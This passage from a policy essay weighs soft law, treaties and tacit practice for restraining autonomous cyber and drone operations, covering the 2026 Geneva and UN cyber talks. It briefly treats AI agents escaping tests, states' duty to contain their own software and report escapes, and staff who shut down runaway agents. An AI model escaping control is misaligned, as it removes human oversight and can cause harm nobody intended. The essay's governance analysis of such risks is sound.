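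This suits autonomous operations because the accused state holds the relevant evidence. If an agent escaped from a test, the test's logs would contain its original instructions, and a government telling the truth could show them to a neutral examiner. It could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs with that examiner every day, so that any log altered afterwards would no longer match. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal anything about the operations, but it couldn't prove that the log was complete, so a state could leave out its worst operations.

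A demand for an explanation should rest on at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as infrastructure that the same group has used before together with hardware or malware linked to it. A network address is not enough on its own. The attackers in Poland worked through hacked machines in several countries. ESET found that one server belonged to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, and it was probably hacked too. If an address were enough, any state with badly protected computers would face repeated demands, and an attacker could route an operation through a rival's territory to embarrass it.

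States might also use these demands to gather intelligence, since asking "who authorised your agent?" is an efficient way to learn how a rival's cyber command works. The accused state should be able to answer in general terms, such as "a unit of our armed forces, for a test that we have now ended", and give the details only to the examiner.

Many governments would lie in their accounts, but a specific lie is more useful to the victim than a refusal to comment because others can check it. After the drone incursion into Poland, for example, analysts could compare the Russian and Belarusian accounts with the wreckage and flight paths. A state that knows it will have to explain an operation within fourteen days also has a reason to keep records, and a planner who has to write down who approved the operation may think harder before approving it.

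## Soft law, treaty or unwritten practice

States could write a restraint norm, including a duty to explain, into a treaty or a voluntary declaration, or they could write nothing and let limits develop through practice. The form affects who joins, how soon, and what a victim may do after a breach. Governments are now arguing about which form to use in two UN forums, one on autonomous weapons and one on cyber security, and Russia takes opposite sides in them.

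### The case for soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) judges how hard an agreement is by how strongly it binds, how precise it is, and how far it lets someone else, such as a court, interpret it. A treaty can therefore be soft if its wording is vague. The paper argues that governments often prefer softer agreements because these take less work to negotiate, require them to give up less sovereignty, and are easier to revise when nobody knows how a technology will develop. The last reason applies strongly to AI agents, since a treaty drafted around what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on AISI's test networks would have been out of date within months.

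In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis describe a norm as a process in which incentives, persuasion and habit lead people to expect certain conduct of one another. Agreeing on a text is one step in that process. On this view, a voluntary rule may restrain officers and engineers more than a treaty would, if they discuss the rule every month and only lawyers read the treaty.

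The speed of an agreement depends at least as much on how many states have to accept it as on whether it is binding, so soft law's reputation for speed is partly undeserved. If 128 states decide by consensus and each independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft, the draft has a 28 percent chance of passing. With ten states, the chance is 90 percent. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and their main product is a list of eleven non-binding principles. The governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines stayed in the same convention but began separate talks outside it in 1996, and they signed a binding treaty fourteen months later.

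The stronger argument for soft law is that states give up less by joining. The landmine treaty was concluded quickly because the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and a norm on cyber and drone operations would be of little use without them.

### The case for a treaty

Treaty campaigners answer that a voluntary rule lasts only while it is convenient. When the United States proposed a "code of conduct" for autonomous weapons in 2021, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) objected that voluntary measures would prepare the way for widespread development and use. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, called treaty negotiations with a deadline "the only credible way" to respond.

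A treaty does give a victim state more than soft law does. Parliaments can turn it into criminal law, a breach can justify countermeasures, and leaving usually takes formal notice. The Red Cross also makes a moral argument. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds, quoted in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), says that letting an algorithm decide who dies crosses a red line, however good the technology becomes. But this argument is about killing, and most of the operations discussed here are not designed to kill anyone.

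Events of the past two years have weakened the claim that binding rules hold when they matter. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion and want the mines. They had to give six months' notice, which a government dropping a voluntary pledge would not have to do. For a norm on NC3, that notice could be valuable because it would give a rival time to ask why a state was leaving. But if operations are deniable, a state can stay in the treaty and break it in secret.

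A binding text can also contain little detail. During the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, AFP saw a draft for a "framework protocol" that would essentially have codified existing humanitarian law, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, this would have been strong on obligation and weak on precision. A voluntary norm that named the controllers of power grids would give a planner more guidance.

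### The case for unwritten practice

Michael Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, doubt that declarations of either kind set the limits in cyberspace. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018), they argue that because networks keep states in constant contact, a state that holds back gives its rivals room to gain ground. States therefore compete continuously, mostly below armed attack, and learn what others will tolerate by acting, meeting resistance and adjusting. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the result "agreed competition", although there is no signed agreement. US Cyber Command adopted the idea of persistent engagement as its doctrine in 2018.

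The record gives some support to those who favor unwritten practice. States have broken into one another's networks for decades, and none has publicly claimed that a cyber operation alone entitled it to go to war. Declared norms appear to have fared worse. China endorsed the UN norm on critical infrastructure, and US officials have since accused it of prepositioning in the networks of American utilities.

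But limits that emerge this way can be bad. If several states keep access to each other's power grids for years and nobody stops them, their practice has arguably made such access acceptable. Tacit bargaining also works by trial and error, which is dangerous when two nuclear powers are testing how much interference with a warning radar the other will tolerate.

Autonomy makes it harder to infer restraint from an attacker's conduct. Suppose an attacker with no policy on hospitals would, by chance, hit a hospital in one of every twenty operations. Twenty operations that spare hospitals would then be weak evidence of restraint, because this attacker would have a 36 percent chance of producing the same record. It takes 59 such operations to bring that chance below 5 percent. By then the attacker may have replaced the model that runs its agents, and the new one may behave differently. A rival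 relying only on observation would have to start counting again, whereas a written instruction to stay out of hospitals can apply to every version.

State practice still matters for both soft law and treaties. If one state signs a text and then ignores it, others will soon ignore it too.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and booby traps. At their five-yearly review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, its parties gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, but the group has no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

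*Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The United States suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and to the presence of observers, which moved much of the week's talks behind closed doors.

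The division between the majority and the other three states was not clear-cut. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO countries, along with China and Iran, as supporting or open to a new protocol, so some of these governments may object less to a protocol than to committing themselves now. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept.

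An earlier dispute over the experts' draft is more relevant to a restraint norm. According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about fifteen hours amending the draft in September and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. The expert group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In November the American delegation told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons. A government can evidently discuss that need at a summit and still resist a written rule on it, even in a non-binding text. The ICRC (2026) considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiation, but wanted to add a ban on weapons that target people directly.

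### The votes in New York

No state can veto a UN General Assembly vote, so these votes show states' opinions more clearly than the Geneva talks do. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026).

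Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) records that the committee's first resolution on the subject won 164 votes in 2023. The number of supporters has therefore not grown, but states are now voting for more than they did in 2023, when they asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions. India voted against the 2023 resolution in the full Assembly but was not among the opponents in 2026. The United States, which neither opposed nor abstained in 2023, moved the other way.

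A vote for the resolution commits a government to little. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, just over half of its 128 members. The states that are ready could start a treaty among themselves, but it would leave out most of the states whose drones are in the news.

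### The UN cyber mechanism

The Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on state conduct in cyberspace, held its first substantive plenary from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia and several other states want any new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, insist that they stay voluntary. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* observes that this division has carried over into the permanent forum, where a consensus rule gives every state close to a veto.

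The plenary settled little beyond procedure. Two thematic groups will work on threats to critical infrastructure and on helping states protect it. Their first meetings are due from 7 to 11 December. China's delegate accused a country he didn't name, clearly the United States, of building AI into its offensive cyber strategy and breaking a taboo on cyber war. The American delegate promised to name the states that threaten cyberspace and started with Iran.

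States had some common ground on practical measures. Russia insisted on binding rules but also pressed for improvements to the UN's voluntary directory of contact points, which governments can use to reach each other after an incident (NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026)).

In October Russia submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee that favoured a binding treaty based on national sovereignty. France said Russia's actions were incompatible with the principles Russia defends there, and Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the mechanism from outside, according to the Senegalese news site PressAfrik. Russia said its text was neutral and followed earlier UN work.

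### Why Russia wants one treaty and blocks the other

Russia's two positions fit its interests, though they look contradictory. At the July plenary, its delegate said the greatest danger was the use of technology to undermine sovereignty and interfere in internal affairs. He also wanted the forum to discuss low-orbit satellite internet and technology companies that work for foreign armed forces. A treaty built on those concerns would constrain the United States and its companies most. Rules on autonomous weapons, however, would restrict drones that Russia is developing while it fights a war.

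The ease of proving a violation may matter too. A cyber treaty without inspections would barely constrain a state that denies its operations, whereas a drone leaves wreckage that can serve as evidence. This is an inference from Russia's conduct, and Russian diplomats would say that the two subjects differ. According to the UN record, an opponent of the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons argued in committee that the answer lay in "the faithful implementation of existing obligations", which is almost exactly what Western governments say about cyberspace.

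The United States is more consistent, since it resists binding rules in both forums. On weapons, it has offered voluntary guidance since at least 2021 and has long argued that the laws of war already apply and that a treaty would be premature. In cyberspace, it prefers to implement the norms already agreed. Western diplomats also fear that a cyber treaty based on sovereignty would legitimise censorship. The Trump administration has also told the First Committee that the UN is not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain".

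The United States would therefore oppose all of a single binding text on cyber and drone operations, and Russia would oppose the part on drones. Both countries have accepted voluntary texts on cyberspace, and neither blocked the experts' report on weapons. Soft law is the only written form that neither country has ruled out for the whole subject, though Russia's behaviour in Geneva suggests that it would be slow to accept even that.

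### The military AI summits and the Political Declaration

Some governments have tried to avoid the UN's consensus rule by meeting elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both the United States and China declined. Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

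The A Coruña text was voluntary, but the two countries that matter most still stayed out. This counts against the idea that states will join an agreement if it asks little of them. Joining has political drawbacks even when it creates no legal obligations, and those drawbacks grow as the text becomes more specific.

The United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree to test their systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This last measure comes close to the duty to contain one's own software. The first version also stated that people should control every action critical to informing and executing decisions on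 nuclear use. The revised text of November 2023, which is the version governments endorsed, omits that sentence.

*Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the summits and the declaration with preparing the ground for a late 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI beyond weapons. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) already found the field a "crowded landscape" in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*. Another declaration would have to offer something the existing ones lack, and none of them names a target that states must leave alone.

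### Which cyber norms would transfer?

Extending the eleven UN cyber norms to military AI would be easier than writing new ones. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study published in September, examines lessons from the cyber talks on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building for future talks on military AI. Some of the norms would suit military AI much better than others.

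The norm against damaging critical infrastructure transfers most easily because it is defined by an effect. A water plant loses its pumps whether malware stops them or a drone hits them, so drafters need only delete the reference to information technology. The norm on protecting emergency response teams could extend to the people who shut down a runaway AI agent or staff an incident channel, since attacking them would prolong an accident that neither side wants.

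The norm on territory needs rewriting because it covers only what a government knowingly allows. A version for AI would also have to require governments to contain their own software and give prompt notice when it escapes.

The norm on reporting software vulnerabilities would transfer worst. When a company learns of a flaw in its web browser, it can issue a patch that benefits every user. A state that discovers how to make a rival's targeting software misclassify a tank as a bus has a military advantage, so it will not report the flaw. States might still report flaws in commercial models that both sides use, since criminals could exploit those too.

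In *Promoting Responsible State Behavior on the Use of AI*, Vignard asks whether the whole UN approach has been too slow and has excluded technologists and companies. Excluding them would do more damage with AI, because governments usually know what their own missiles can do, but only Anthropic could describe how GTG-1002 had used the company's models. Yet Russia blocked several organisations from the July plenary, and European states rejected some Russian ones.

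### Operations that fall between the forums

Each forum has its own subject, and an operation that combines two subjects can fall outside both forums. In the table, "covers" means only that the operation falls within the forum's subject, whether or not any rule forbids it. All four operations are hypothetical and begin in peacetime.

| Operation | UN cyber mechanism | Weapons convention | Political Declaration |
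|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency's AI agent wipes a grid's controllers | Covers it | Doesn't cover it | Unclear, because the text concerns military use |
| Unarmed naval drones block a port | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it | Covers the navy's use of AI |
| Malware blinds the port's cameras while the drones arrive | Covers the malware only | Doesn't cover it | Covers the navy's use of AI |
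| An armed drone selects and attacks a border post | Doesn't cover it | Covers it, if the attack starts an armed conflict | Covers it |

The weapons convention doesn't cover most of these operations because it applies in armed conflict and its current talks concern lethal systems. The cyber mechanism doesn't cover drones. Some delegations in July also asked it not to duplicate other UN work on AI governance, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. That is sensible, but it could leave an AI agent's choice of targets to a weapons forum that doesn't consider the agent a weapon.

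Two forums that each judged half of the operation against the port would find two minor incidents and miss the effect of combining them. If the cameras fail for an hour on a quiet night, it is a nuisance for the harbour master. If a dozen unarmed boats appear in the channel while the cameras work, the coastguard can see that they carry nothing. When both happen together, nobody knows whether the boats hold explosives, and the port closes for a day.

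Drones have already been used in cyber operations outside the laboratory. In 2022 a security researcher described two drones found on the roof of an American financial firm, carrying equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Nobody has publicly tied them to a state. A cyber forum would discuss the break-in, while aviation regulators would handle the flight that made it possible.

The gap is different for nuclear command systems. A 2025 First Committee text, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), calls for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It covers how states run their own systems but doesn't call on them to stay out of their rivals' systems.

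Drafters could close much of the gap by writing a norm that describes effects, adding "by any means", and proposing the same sentence in each forum. A state could also adopt it alone, as the United States did with its pledge on anti-satellite tests, and cite it wherever the subject came up. In a forum, however, members would have to accept a sentence that reaches beyond their usual subject, and a state that disliked the norm could object on that ground without defending the operations it would restrict.

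### Does soft law harden?

Abbott and Snidal see soft law as sometimes a step toward binding rules and sometimes an end in itself. Two cases show how much the outcomes can differ.

In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on warning other countries about radioactive releases that might cross a border. When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The guidelines had failed their first serious test, as treaty campaigners would predict, but negotiators were able to use them as a starting text. In September 1986 governments adopted a binding convention on early notification, which the Soviet Union signed and which entered into force the next month. The convention left each state to decide whether to report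 accidents with nuclear weapons.

The eleven cyber norms have not moved in the same way. Ten years after the experts agreed on them, the United Nations (2025) report that closed the previous round of cyber talks still called them "voluntary, non-binding", and added only that states could develop more norms over time. Their status had not changed despite alarming events in those years, including NotPetya and the attack on Viasat's network. Governments have often cited the norms, but this doesn't create customary law while those same governments insist that the norms are not law.

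Chernobyl was an accident, and the rule that followed only required states to notify others of such accidents. Some of the governments that would have to turn the cyber norms into law carry out the attacks themselves, and they would have to give up operations they find useful. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but the difference suggests that a duty to report escaped agents could become binding long before a ban on disabling power grids does. The break-in at Hugging Face was a mild accident of this kind. If a worse one creates sudden demand for a treaty, negotiators who already have a voluntary notification text will work faster.
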